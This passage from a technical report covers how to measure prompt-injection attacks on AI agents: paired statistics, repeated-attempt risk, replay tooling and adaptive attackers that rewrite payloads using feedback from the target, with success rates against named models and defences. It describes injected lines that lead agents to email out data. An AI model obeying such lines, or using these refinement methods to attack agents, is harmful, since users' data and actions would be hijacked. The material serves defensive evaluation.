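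The ATOBench totals bound the exact p-values even without the outcome of each pair. In the database task, 33 pairs succeeded only in the control run and none succeeded only under attack. If the rule had no effect, a split this uneven would have a probability of about one in four billion. In the basket task, the total fell from 34 to 30. Even the split most favourable to finding an effect, 4 to 0, gives p = 0.125, so the drop could easily be chance.

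Pairing runs of the same task removes much of the variation caused by differences in task difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for this reduction. If two models' scores on the same questions have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of their difference without requiring extra runs. Recent studies of agents also use pairing. *ASPI*, for instance, applied the exact McNemar test to its matched injection runs.

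### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can send a payload many times needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If an attack succeeds in 2% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%, so a low per-attempt rate can still mean that a patient attacker is likely to succeed.

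Measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 study by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The fourth column shows the rate the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

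| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |

The formula fails because the chance of success varies from case to case. Suppose an agent obeys half of the attacks 4% of the time and never obeys the other half. The average is still 2%, but after 100 attempts at each, the success rate is

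0.5 × (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) ≈ 49%,

not 87%. Extra attempts can't help where the chance is zero.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this variation to predict the risk from many attempts. They make a limited number of attempts on each case, estimate how unevenly the chances are spread, and extrapolate. If R is the success rate after n attempts, their prediction for a larger number N is

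1 − (1 − R) × (n/N)^α,

where a smaller α means that risk grows more slowly. From 100 attempts per case, the method predicted the rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Feng and colleagues also found that one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. They tested harmful chat requests, not agents, so the fitted values don't carry over to agent tests, but the two warnings probably do: a single-attempt rate can't give the risk from many attempts, and it may not even rank attacks correctly.

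For smaller numbers of attempts, no extrapolation is necessary. If c of n recorded attempts on a case succeeded, the estimated chance of at least one success in k ≤ n attempts is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With one success in 20 runs, ten attempts have an estimated 50% chance of success. The estimate assumes separate attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure is doing something else, and *Cortex* counts such a sequence as a single trial.

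### Runs that share a task

Ten runs of one task contain less information than one run of each of ten tasks. Suppose a tester runs ten tasks ten times each, and the attack always succeeds on two tasks and never on the others. The success rate is 20%. Treating the 100 runs as independent gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 4 percentage points. But repeating a task gave the same result every time, so the tester has only ten independent outcomes, and the correct standard error is 12.6 points.

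Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each task before squaring them:

SE = √( Σ (sum of deviations in task t)² ) / n,

where each deviation is a run's score minus the overall average. In the example, each of the two vulnerable tasks contributes 8² and each of the other eight contributes 2², for a total of 160. The square root, divided by 100, is 0.126. On one reading test, whose questions share passages of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one.

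Security tests often have this structure. AgentDojo, for instance, reuses the same user tasks and attacker goals across its 629 cases. Ahmed and Abbas's experiment is an extreme example. Its 10,200 recorded runs came from 180 distinct requests to models, which came from 15 task set-ups. Because the models were deterministic, the repeats added no evidence about the attacks.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable with few tasks. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave accurate intervals at every sample size. Paired runs can also be analyzed by task. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) ran 30 security tasks with five random seeds each and averaged the difference between two versions of a model for each task. It then randomly reversed the signs of these averages many times to see how often chance produces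 a gap as large as the observed one.

Running some tasks more often than others can distort the attack success rate as well as its error. If an attack succeeds in 50 of 100 runs on one task and in none of 10 on another, the pooled rate is 45%, but the average of the two task rates is 25%. A report should state which rate it uses.

### Many comparisons

The more comparisons a tester runs, the more likely at least one false alarm becomes. If each comparison has a 5% false alarm rate, ten independent comparisons with no real differences have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of producing at least one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, treats many models crossed with many benchmarks as normal in such data.

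The Holm–Bonferroni method is a common correction for multiple tests. For ten tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026) used it in a study of malicious agents in teams that write code. In one configuration, the team with the saboteur outperformed the control, with an uncorrected p of 0.021. That is below the 0.05 threshold for a single test, but among ten tests it would be significant only if at least eight smaller p-values had already passed.

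ATOBench has 15 combinations of model and rule, so the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/15 ≈ 0.0033. The strongest individual results are the drops from nine successes to zero for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 in the database task. Each has an exact p of 0.0039, so none of the 15 combinations passes on its own. Those two would pass with the mid-p test, which is why a tester should choose the test before seeing the results. The pooled database result is beyond reasonable doubt, but claims about a particular model, such as GPT-5.5's large drop in the token task, need more than 15 pairs.

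### Crashes, refusals and missing outcomes

Some runs end without a usable outcome. In Ahmed and Abbas's corrected results, 84 of the 180 requests were invalid because the agent's output did not meet the format the system required. For one model, all 45 requests were invalid. Counting them as resistance would have given that model a perfect security score even though it completed no valid tests. Ahmed and Abbas keep invalid requests in the total as a separate category and show the success rate among valid requests alongside it.

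Dropping invalid runs is safe only if the attack did not cause them. A payload might crash the scaffold or trigger a provider's safety filter, and discarding those runs would hide an effect of the attack. Comparing the number of invalid runs in each condition helps detect this. In Ahmed and Abbas's main comparison, 25 of 56 runs were invalid for the clean text and 26 of 56 for each hostile version, so there is no sign that the attacks caused the failures.

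Refusals also need to be compared between the control and attack runs. If an agent refuses the task in both, the pair provides no evidence about the payload's effect. If it refuses only in the attack run, it may have protected the user, but it has also let the attacker stop the user's work.

When outcomes are missing, the tester can calculate the result twice, counting them all as failures and then all as successes. In ATOBench's token task, 57 pairs of runs succeeded in the control run and reached the altered response in the attacked run, but nine of them had no usable outcome under attack. Agents succeeded again in 38 of the other 48, or 79%. Counting the nine as failures gives a rate of 67%, and counting them as successes gives 82.5%. The tester should also decide in advance which errors justify a rerun and apply that rule to both conditions. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to repeat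 only the runs with inconvenient results.

### Choosing the number of runs

The number of runs should follow from the smallest difference that would matter. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference δ, Miller's formula requires about

n = 7.84 × V / δ²

pairs, where V is the variance of the difference within a pair. For yes-or-no outcomes, V = d − δ², where d is the share of pairs whose two runs differ. If d is 28%, as in the 50-pair example, detecting a 20-point difference takes 7.84 × 0.24 / 0.04 ≈ 47 pairs. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 212. A small pilot can supply an estimate of d, and the exact McNemar test needs somewhat more pairs than the formula suggests.

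To support a claim that an agent resists an attack, a tester needs about 380 runs without a successful attack to bring the Wilson upper bound on the success rate down to 1%. Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The tester should fix the number of pairs before starting. Adding pairs until the p-value drops below 0.05 makes a false alarm more likely, because each check is another opportunity for one. A large p-value doesn't prove that two agents are equally safe, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. To claim equal safety, the tester has to decide beforehand how large a difference would still be negligible, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within those limits. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this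 with its equivalence bounds.

Repeating the same tasks eventually stops helping much. In one of Miller's examples, two models answer 198 questions. Asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference between the models from about 13 points to 7.5, but unlimited repeats would reduce it only to about 6.6. Once a tester has several runs of each task, adding new tasks helps more than repeating the old ones.

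## Replaying recorded runs

Repeated trials measure how often an attack works. A developer who has just changed an agent's code often wants to know only whether last week's failed run would still fail. Running the agent again may not answer this, because the model's replies vary and a web page the agent reads may have changed. A replay avoids both problems by giving the agent, or part of it, recorded responses in place of live ones.

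### Full replay, partial replay and live reruns

| Method | What runs live | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full replay | Only the scaffold's own code; every model reply and tool result comes from the record | Does the code still handle the recorded run in the same way? |
| Partial replay | The parts the tester chooses, such as a new model or a new email tool | What does this part do in the recorded situation? |
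| Live rerun | Everything | How does the whole agent behave now? |

Suppose the library agent read the hidden line and emailed the address book to a stranger. The developer then adds a check to the email tool to block unknown recipients. A full replay returns the stored "email sent" result without running the tool, so it can't test the check. A partial replay supplies the stored page and model replies, then runs the updated tool with the recorded recipient. In a live rerun, the model might ignore the hidden line and never call the tool.

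Sources use "replay" loosely. Some use it for what *NovaFabric* calls re-execution with a live model, which is a partial replay in this report's terms. Rescoring a saved trace is not a replay, because no part of the agent runs.

### When the agent asks something new

The simplest replay returns recorded responses in order. This fails when the agent makes a new request, as Khatchadourian warned. Suppose the recording contains the opening-hours page, with its hidden line, and then the events page. A new model starts by searching the site for holiday closures. The replay returns the opening-hours page instead of search results, so the payload reaches an agent that never requested that page, and every later response is off by one.

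Comparing requests prevents a replay from giving the agent the wrong recorded page. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that finds each stored model reply by a hash of the whole request, including the system prompt, the model's name and the tool definitions. It finds tool results by the tool's name and arguments. However, changing a single word in the system prompt changes the hash, so the stored reply no longer matches.

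A store that keeps one answer per request can't reproduce a run in which identical requests get different answers. Under ATOBench's basket rule, for example, the first two reads return a false basket and the third returns the real one. SymTrace, a replay system presented in *Repair or Resample* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), handles repeated requests correctly by checking both a request's content and its position in the run.

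When nothing in the record matches, the harness has three options.

| Option | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | No invented or outdated response enters the run | The run has no outcome |
| Go live | The agent can continue with a real response | The response may have changed, and the action may have real effects |
| Return a declared default | The run continues and stays repeatable | The agent reacts to something that no server ever returned |

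SymTrace stops at any mismatch. ActiveGraph's strict mode also stops and reports the first event that differs, while its permissive mode makes a fresh call. Stopping works well for testing changed code, where an unexpected request is useful to know about. It works less well for comparing models, because the more a new model differs from the old one, the more of its runs stop early. The tester has to treat these runs as missing outcomes, which makes the success rate less certain.

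Sending an unmatched request to the live service brings back the changes that the recording was meant to exclude. Luan and colleagues describe a case in which Wikipedia responded normally during the original run but returned a "too many requests" error to a live request during the replay. A live response may also lack the payload, unless the traffic still passes through the harness's rules. If the unmatched request sends an email, that email may reach a real person.

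A default response such as "page not found" avoids both problems, but it can make the agent give up, and an outcome check would then count the run as one in which the agent resisted the attack. The tester should mark every default response in the trace and report the affected runs separately.

### How Chronicle replays part of a run

Chronicle, which dates from September 2026, turns a recorded incident into a test that developers can run after each change. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe the process:

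1. The developer marks the agent's boundaries, the points where it calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. Each mark takes one line of code.
2. During a run, Chronicle saves the input and output every time the agent crosses a boundary, along with details such as the model version.
3. It numbers the crossings by name. Three calls to a boundary called "agent" become agent[1], agent[2] and agent[3].
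4. For a replay, the developer chooses which crossings run live with new code. The others are stubbed, meaning that they return their stored outputs.
5. If the agent crosses a stubbed boundary more or fewer times than in the recording, the replay stops with an error.
6. A check written by the developer decides whether the test passes, for example by confirming that the tool refused an order.

Chawla and Koul call this "cut-point replay". Step 5 counts each name separately, so it doesn't detect a change of order. If the agent used to look up an account before asking for approval and now looks it up afterwards, the counts stay the same and the replay continues.

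In one of their examples, a trading agent is asked to make a trade worth about $1,000 but confuses the dollar amount with the number of shares, and the tool sells 1,000 shares for about $190,000. At $190 a share, the correct order is about five shares. The developer then adds a cap on the value of an order.

The test stubs agent[1], the model call that led to the order, so the tool receives the same arguments as before. The order tool, place_order[1], runs live with the new code, and agent[2], the model's reply, then runs live too. The test passes if the cap blocks the sale.

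| Version of the order tool | Cut-point test | Test with every boundary stubbed |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | Fails | Fails |
| Cap added | Passes | Fails |
| Cap added, harmless edit elsewhere | Passes | Fails |

If a replay stubs every boundary, the tool's code never runs. The replay returns the stored result, which still shows a sale of 1,000 shares, so the test fails even after the developer has fixed the fault.

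### Results on six incidents

Chawla and Koul built six small incidents, including the trade, a refund for the wrong amount, an email to too many people and the deletion of a production file. Only one, in which a payment goes to a substituted account, involves an injection. On all six, the cut-point tests failed the faulty code and passed both the fix and the harmless edit. In 20 full replays of the set, no run diverged from its recording.

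For a harder check, Chawla and Koul made 192 mutants of the fixed tools, each a copy with one small deliberate error, such as a reversed comparison. A test catches a mutant if it gives a different verdict on the mutant than on the correct fix. The cut-point tests caught 51 mutants, and the tests with every boundary stubbed caught none.

None of the 141 uncaught mutants let the recorded unsafe action through. In 31, the error changed a detail that the check doesn't cover, such as a status label, while the tool still blocked the action. The other 110 behaved like the correct fix on the recorded input. For example, if the cap is $10,000, a mutant might block orders of "$10,000 or more" instead of "more than $10,000". Both versions block a $190,000 order, so no test built from that recording can distinguish them. Excluding these 110, the tests caught 51 of 82 mutants, or 62%.

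The benchmark used simple programs with fixed replies in place of real models. The 20 matching replays therefore show that Chronicle returns its stored outputs correctly, but they don't test whether a live model would repeat itself. The cut-point tests have the same limit, because their "live" agent[2] was also one of these programs. A real model might respond to a blocked order by splitting it into smaller ones. Chawla and Koul used a real model, Qwen3.5 4B, only to check whether recording slowed it down, and they detected no delay.

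They also wrote the incidents, fixes and checks together, and each incident has only three steps. The results are good evidence that the mechanism works, but only weak evidence of how many faults it would catch in a deployed agent.

### Partial replay with a live model

Luan and colleagues provide the evidence that Chronicle lacks. They ran 200 web tasks in each of three multi-agent frameworks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash at temperature zero, and collected 536 failed runs. Human annotators marked the step where each failure began. SymTrace then replayed each run up to that step and let the model and tools continue live.

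The same failure recurred in 80.78% of these attempts, compared with 67.97% when the researchers restarted the whole task. It recurred in all three attempts for 52.43% of the failed runs with partial replay and 41.42% with restarts. Even with an identical history, nearly one attempt in five did not reproduce the same failure. In one case, three attempts from the same history produced three different unsupported answers.

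Partial replay helped more when SymTrace could reuse more of the run. The advantage was 9.80 percentage points when SymTrace reused only two or three steps, which happened in 71% of cases, and 25.69 points when it reused nine or more. The method should therefore be most useful for attacks that take effect late in a long run, although none of these failures was an attack.

A model judged whether two failures were the same. The researchers checked 72 of its verdicts and confirmed five errors, all of them repeats that the model had classified as different failures. The true repeat rates are therefore probably slightly higher than the reported ones.

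### NovaFabric's five modes

NovaFabric stores each agent run as a sealed set of files. *NovaFabric*, which described version 0.107.0 in October 2026, lists five replay modes, but only two of them run any of the agent's code.

| Mode | Runs the agent's code? | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | No | A read-only view of the record, available for every run |
| Semantic | No | A score for how similar the stored replies are as text |
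| Exact | No | A report on whether the run meets the conditions for exact repetition |
| Mocked | Yes | A rerun with stored model replies and stored results from MCP tools |
| Intervention | Yes | A rerun in which the tester substitutes different model replies; still experimental |

Despite their names, "exact" mode reruns nothing and "semantic" mode compares wording rather than meaning. The *NovaFabric* paper from September defined exact mode as rerunning the agent with the same model and software, and semantic mode as rerunning it, possibly with a different model, and having a judge compare the meanings. Because the definitions have changed, a test report that mentions an "exact replay" should also give the software version.

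Mocked mode comes closest to a full replay. In the September evaluation, it made no live model calls in ten replays, but only two finished within the 300-second limit. At that time, NovaFabric stored the tools' results but did not use them, so the agent's tools tried to contact real servers. This would be dangerous when replaying an attack, because the stored model reply that triggered the email would go to a working email tool, which could send the address book again.

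The October version also returns stored results for MCP tools and for Python tools that the developer declared in advance. The October document reports no new measurements, so it is unknown how many of the ten replays would now finish.

When NovaFabric can't answer a tool call from the record, it classifies the call by its possible effects, from none to an external side effect. It runs the call live only if the operator has allowed that class, and it classifies every unanswered MCP call as "unknown". NovaFabric reports network connections during a replay but doesn't block them, so testers still need to isolate the machine.

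By default, a mocked replay fails if the agent makes a request with no stored response, or if a stored response is unused at the end. The `--permissive` option turns these failures into warnings, but it also sends some unsupported model calls to the real provider. In a security test, the rule about unused responses can make a successful fix look like a failed replay. For example, if a new check stops the agent from calling the email tool, the stored email result may go unused. The tester has to read the record of the divergence to find out whether the fix caused the failure.

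The tester also has to plan for replay before the incident. At its standard recording level, NovaFabric keeps only hashes of some tools' results, and the harness can't return a hash to the agent in place of the result.

### Security tests on every code change

Many software teams use continuous integration (CI), which runs tests automatically whenever a developer changes the code. Some of these, called regression tests, check that the change has not brought back a known fault. OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness* applies this method to agents, whose old weaknesses can return after a change to a prompt, model, tool, memory or approval step.

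Each test is a scenario file. It contains the user's request, any untrusted text the agent will receive, the tools the agent may and may not use, and the checks to apply. The harness can use the file in three ways:

- A dry run confirms that the file is valid.
- Trace mode applies the checks to a saved trace.
- Live mode sends the scenario to a running agent and checks the trace that comes back.

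Only live mode can detect a regression in the agent. A saved trace gets the same verdict even if the agent's code has changed, so trace mode is mainly useful for testing the checks.

OWASP supplies two small demonstration agents for a scenario in which a retrieved document contains text meant to trigger an outgoing email. The vulnerable agent calls the email tool and fails. The hardened agent makes no tool calls and passes, and its trace also confirms that the untrusted text reached it. Running both shows that the scenario can distinguish a safe agent from an unsafe one.

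Version 0.1.0 checks for four things: forbidden tool calls, a change of goal, secret text that the tester has listed in advance, and messages to unapproved recipients. All four checks depend on the trace, which in live mode comes from the agent's side. A scaffold that leaves a tool call out of its log, as SWE-agent sometimes did, could pass the tool check despite making a forbidden call. The goal check depends on the agent even more, because it compares the expected goal with the one the agent reports.

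By default, the program reports success to the CI service even when a check fails. The option `--exit-on-fail` changes this, but a result of "not run" still counts as success. OWASP's basic example includes a check for leaked secrets that version 0.1.0 does not implement, so the overall result can be "not run" while the CI service shows a pass. A team should make its own script reject any result other than "pass".

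The project is still young. PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, dates version 0.1.0 to May 17, 2026, and OWASP describes the project as in "early Incubator development", without a stable scenario format. *From Single Files to Scenario Suites*, by the contributor Adeyan, describes a later addition that validates a whole folder of scenarios at once, but lists a tool for running whole suites among the open tasks. Work seems to have continued into the summer, since *Inside the OWASP Agent Security Regression Harness Project*, SC Media's July 28, 2026 interview with the project's leader, covers plans for its growth.

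Live tests are an awkward fit for CI, where each build must clearly pass or fail. A few live runs can easily miss an attack that works only occasionally, and false alarms add up across scenarios. If an agent has a 2% chance of failing each of 50 scenarios, about 64% of builds would fail even if nothing had changed.

Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. The agents usually failed these difficult tasks, so many of the first successes were probably lucky. A model judge adds further variation. Giskard's *Run the Scan in CI*, a guide to running that company's agent tests on each proposed code change, warns that a judge's verdict can differ between runs and that one new failure may not be a regression.

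A replay with stored model replies is fast and has no model costs, so it can run on every change and block the change if the replay fails. Replaying Chronicle's six incidents took less than four milliseconds. Live scenarios need repeated runs and a threshold for the failure rate, so they are better run nightly and whenever the model or system prompt changes.

### New models, hidden state and new attacks

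A stored reply shows what the model did in the original run. If a team replaces the model and then runs a full replay, the new model never receives a request, and the test passes or fails exactly as before. ActiveGraph's strict mode guards against this mistake because the model's name is part of the hash, so no stored reply matches after the change.

The tester can run the new model live on the stored observations. As with a threat snapshot, the tester assumes that the agent would have reached the recorded moment. The result can show whether the new model obeys the hidden line there, but not how often its users would encounter it.

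Replay errors also arise when a result depends on information that never crosses a recorded boundary. A Chronicle replay is faithful only if each stored output depends entirely on the stored input. Suppose a test replays a run to see whether a new recipient check blocks an email. The email tool also allows only ten messages a day and reads the current count from a database. In the recorded run, the count was two and the email was sent. In the replay, the tool runs live, reads a count of ten and rejects the email. The test passes because of the daily limit, even if the recipient check doesn't work.

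*Proof of Execution* includes the same condition in a theorem, proving that a replay reaches the original result if no hidden input affects any step. ActiveGraph forbids its components to read the clock or generate random numbers directly, but it can't enforce the rule in advance. A component that breaks the rule works normally in the first run. Strict replay later reports the difference, while permissive replay lets it pass.

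Some events that do happen at a boundary are also missing from the replay. Chronicle doesn't yet reproduce an error that a stubbed tool raised in the original run, and it doesn't capture tool calls that run in parallel. If an attack worked only because a security check crashed, a replay that returns a normal result instead of the error would test a different run.

Finally, a fix can stop the recorded attack and nothing else. A check that blocks only the stranger's exact address passes the replay but would still let through an email to the attacker's second address. In the trading example, a cap of $10,000 blocks the $190,000 order but allows 20 separate orders of $9,500, which total the same amount. A developer can add these cases by editing the stored arguments by hand and checking that the tool still refuses. That covers only the variants the developer thinks of, and an attacker can search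 for others.

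## Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

A tester can rerun a recorded attack word for word, but an attacker whose payload fails will probably try a different one. Repeatable tests and realistic tests therefore seem to conflict:

1. A repeatable test needs fixed attacks, so that a second team can give its agent the same payloads.
2. Real attackers change their payloads after a failure.
3. A good score on a fixed set of attacks may therefore not show that an agent is secure.

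The second premise is true of anyone who targets a particular agent and can see how it responds. It is less clearly true of someone who plants one line on thousands of web pages and never checks the result. But feedback is easy to get, because if a payload makes the agent contact the attacker's address, the attacker learns that it worked.

The first premise is easier to give up. Repeating a run exactly requires the same payloads, but a second team can reproduce the success rate with entirely new payloads if it uses the same attacker, meaning the same procedure for generating them.

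### How far apart the two scores are

Some of the widest gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks appear in tests of defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. Two of the defences work through the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against these two in as few as 1% of cases, while a search that kept rewriting the payloads succeeded in more than 95%.

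Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out scoring errors. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. Their success rates therefore don't predict how often an attacker with limited resources would succeed.

*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) limited the number of attempts and tested models from 2026. Its program puts a payload in the agent's context, runs the agent and classifies the outcome as success, partial success, detected or ignored. A second language model then rewrites the payload using the outcome, the agent's reply and earlier attempts. The table compares the benchmarks' own payloads with the refined ones.

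| Model | AgentDojo: fixed | AgentDojo: refined | InjecAgent: fixed | InjecAgent: refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 33.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 26.5% | 2.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 32.4% | 3.6% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 47.8% | 3.2% | 90.3% |

On AgentDojo, the four models kept the same order. On InjecAgent, the fixed payloads succeeded in at most nine of 248 cases against any model, so all four looked about equally safe. Attack success against DeepSeek and Qwen differed by one case with the fixed payloads, but by 26 percentage points with the refined ones.

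The same program attacked the coding agent Claude Code and achieved five of nine goals, compared with one for unrefined payloads. Claude Code was running on MiniMax-M2.1 instead of Claude, with every tool call approved automatically. The result doesn't show how Claude Code performs with its usual model and a user who reviews its actions.

In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) used an agent called PIMiner as the attacker. It keeps written notes on strategies and consults them for each new case. On 30 InjecAgent cases, it succeeded every time within ten attempts against GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5-nano. In an earlier study, fixed payloads succeeded in 0% to 3% of cases. That study used a different selection of cases, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. *PISmith* (2026), which trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning, reports a 95% success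 rate against GPT-5-nano for the trained attacker and 0% for every fixed attack.

### Feedback or just more attempts

An adaptive attacker gets both feedback and more attempts, and more attempts raise the chance of at least one success even if the attacker learns nothing. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separates the two effects. In its 21 scenarios, an attacker model controls one piece of text, such as an invoice or a support ticket, and tries to get a target model to reveal a secret or make a wrong decision. The attacker has up to 15 attempts, and the target starts afresh each time. After each attempt, the attacker sees the target's reply and the result of the outcome check.

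Three models each played both roles, with 315 contests per target. Jain and colleagues scored the saved contests at several cut-offs.

| Attempts allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising at the fifteenth attempt, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. Claude's rate is slightly higher than GPT-5.4's after 10 attempts and slightly lower after 15, but differences this small could be due to chance.

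In a separate experiment on three scenarios, every attacker had 15 attempts. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the target's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without this history won none of 36. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the target approved code that the attacker had already repaired. Excluding them leaves 11 wins to none, which still shows that the history made the difference.

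That result is easy to interpret because only the attacker's access to history changed. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) also presents an adaptive method that isolates variables, drawn from a study of 14 models.

The near-zero rates for first attempts partly result from how Jain and colleagues chose their scenarios, which they revised so that attacks could succeed over several rounds. A first attempt may work more often in other scenarios. The targets also had no tools, and an attack counted as successful if the output contained a forbidden piece of text, decision or simulated action.

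### What a second team can repeat

An adaptive test is repeatable only if the report describes the attacker as carefully as the agent.

| What to record | IterInject on AgentDojo | PIMiner | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker model | Qwen3-8B | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Starting material | The benchmark's payloads and ten types of disguise | Notes on strategies, up to three chosen per case | The scenario's objective |
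| Attempt budget | 7 per disguise | 10 per case | 15 per contest |
| Feedback | Outcome label, explanation and the agent's reply | Final output and whether the attack succeeded | The reply and the result of the check |
| Stopping rule | Success, or 3 to 5 attempts without improvement | Success or the tenth attempt | Success or the fifteenth attempt |

The stated attack budget can leave out attempts made before the test. PIMiner built its notes in eight training rounds of 20 cases, with up to ten attempts per case, or as many as 1,600 attempts in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four models it practised on. PIMiner then succeeded against Sonnet in 6 of 21 new cases on the first attempt and in 9 within ten. Against Claude Opus 4.5, which it had not practised on, it succeeded in only 1 of 21. Practice may explain part of the difference, but not all of it, since PIMiner succeeded in 16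 of 21 cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had not practised on either.

The order of the cases matters too. IterInject and PIMiner both apply what they learn from one case to later ones, so a second team that repeats the test with the cases shuffled faces a slightly different attacker.

The report should also state whether the target agent remembers earlier attempts. When Jain and colleagues let the target keep its memory and left the attacker's instructions unchanged, successful attacks fell from 31 of 54 to 17 of 54.

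A written description of the procedure may not be enough to reproduce it. To compare IterInject with AgentVigil, an older search program whose code was not public, Chen and colleagues rebuilt AgentVigil from its paper. Any difference between the two programs' scores could be partly due to how they rebuilt it.

The log should contain every attempt, including failures, so that a reader can calculate the success rate at a smaller budget, as Jain and colleagues did, without running the search again. Rescoring the logged attempts with a different outcome check is less reliable, because the attacker would have received different feedback from that check and might have written different payloads.

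Some evidence suggests that success rates repeat even when the payloads change. In one of Jain and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new attacks for three batches of 30 contests against each target. It won 6, 8 and 10 contests against another copy of itself, 9, 10 and 9 against GPT-5.4, and 18, 20 and 20 against Gemini. One team ran all these batches with one set-up, so another laboratory might get different rates. IterInject's figures come from a single run, so it is unclear how much the results of a second search would differ.

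### Rerunning the attacks that a search found

Once a search has finished, the tester can save the successful payloads and run them again. This takes less compute than a new search, but it shows only whether the old attacks still work, not whether the same attacker can find others. For example, blocking only the stranger's address could stop the saved attacks but not new ones found by another search.

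Jain and colleagues measured how often saved attacks still work. They took the full sequence of payloads from each of 62 successful contests and replayed it three times against each of the three models. The replays succeeded 125 out of 186 times (67%) against the original target, but only 44 out of 372 times (12%) against the other two models.

The first figure means that even a proven attack often fails on a given replay, so one failed replay is weak evidence of a fix. The second means that a set of attacks found against one model will tend to make other models look more secure than they are. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related problem in a test by the security company Gray Swan, which replayed 85 recorded agent runs on the Beam model from the point where the payload enters. The program that wrote the payloads had trained against Claude models, so the report advises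 caution in comparing models.

Attacks also transfer unevenly between models. Attacks found against GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26 of 36 replays against Gemini, but those found against Gemini succeeded in only 6 of 114 replays against GPT-5.4. A fair comparison of models therefore requires either searching for new attacks against each one or using a set drawn equally from attacks found against each.

### The attacker's skill and budget

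The main objection to adaptive tests is that their results depend on the attacker. AgentDojo includes optional defences that delimit untrusted text or repeat the user's request, much like Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. IterInject succeeded against them in 18.8% and 14.9% of cases on DeepSeek, whereas Nasr and colleagues reported success rates above 95% for both. Differences between the tested models may explain some of the gap. Still, a developer who took the lower figures as "the adaptive rate" would badly underestimate how often a stronger attacker could succeed.

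Other comparisons change only the attacker. In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 won 53 of 315 contests and GPT-5.4 won 17 against the same three targets. Wang and colleagues gave PIMiner's notes to an older search method, and its success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 14% to 52%. An attacker model may also refuse to write some attacks, which makes the target look safer than it is.

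Adaptive tests are still useful despite these results, but the rate they measure applies to one attacker and one budget, and a better attacker could exceed it. Using several attackers helps. In Jain and colleagues' study, the three models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful payloads as the best of them alone, though they also ran three times as many contests.

A search that finds no successful attack is hard to interpret. Narisetty (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, studied defences that enforce fixed rules outside the model. The paper concludes that its result is consistent with such defences being harder to beat than detection inside the model, but does not establish this. IterInject's results hint at the same thing, since both fixed and refined payloads succeeded in only 0.4% of cases against AgentDojo's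 tool filter, a defence that isolates tool calls from untrusted content. The low rate is more convincing when the defence's design also gives a reason why rewording a payload shouldn't help.

### What fixed sets can still do

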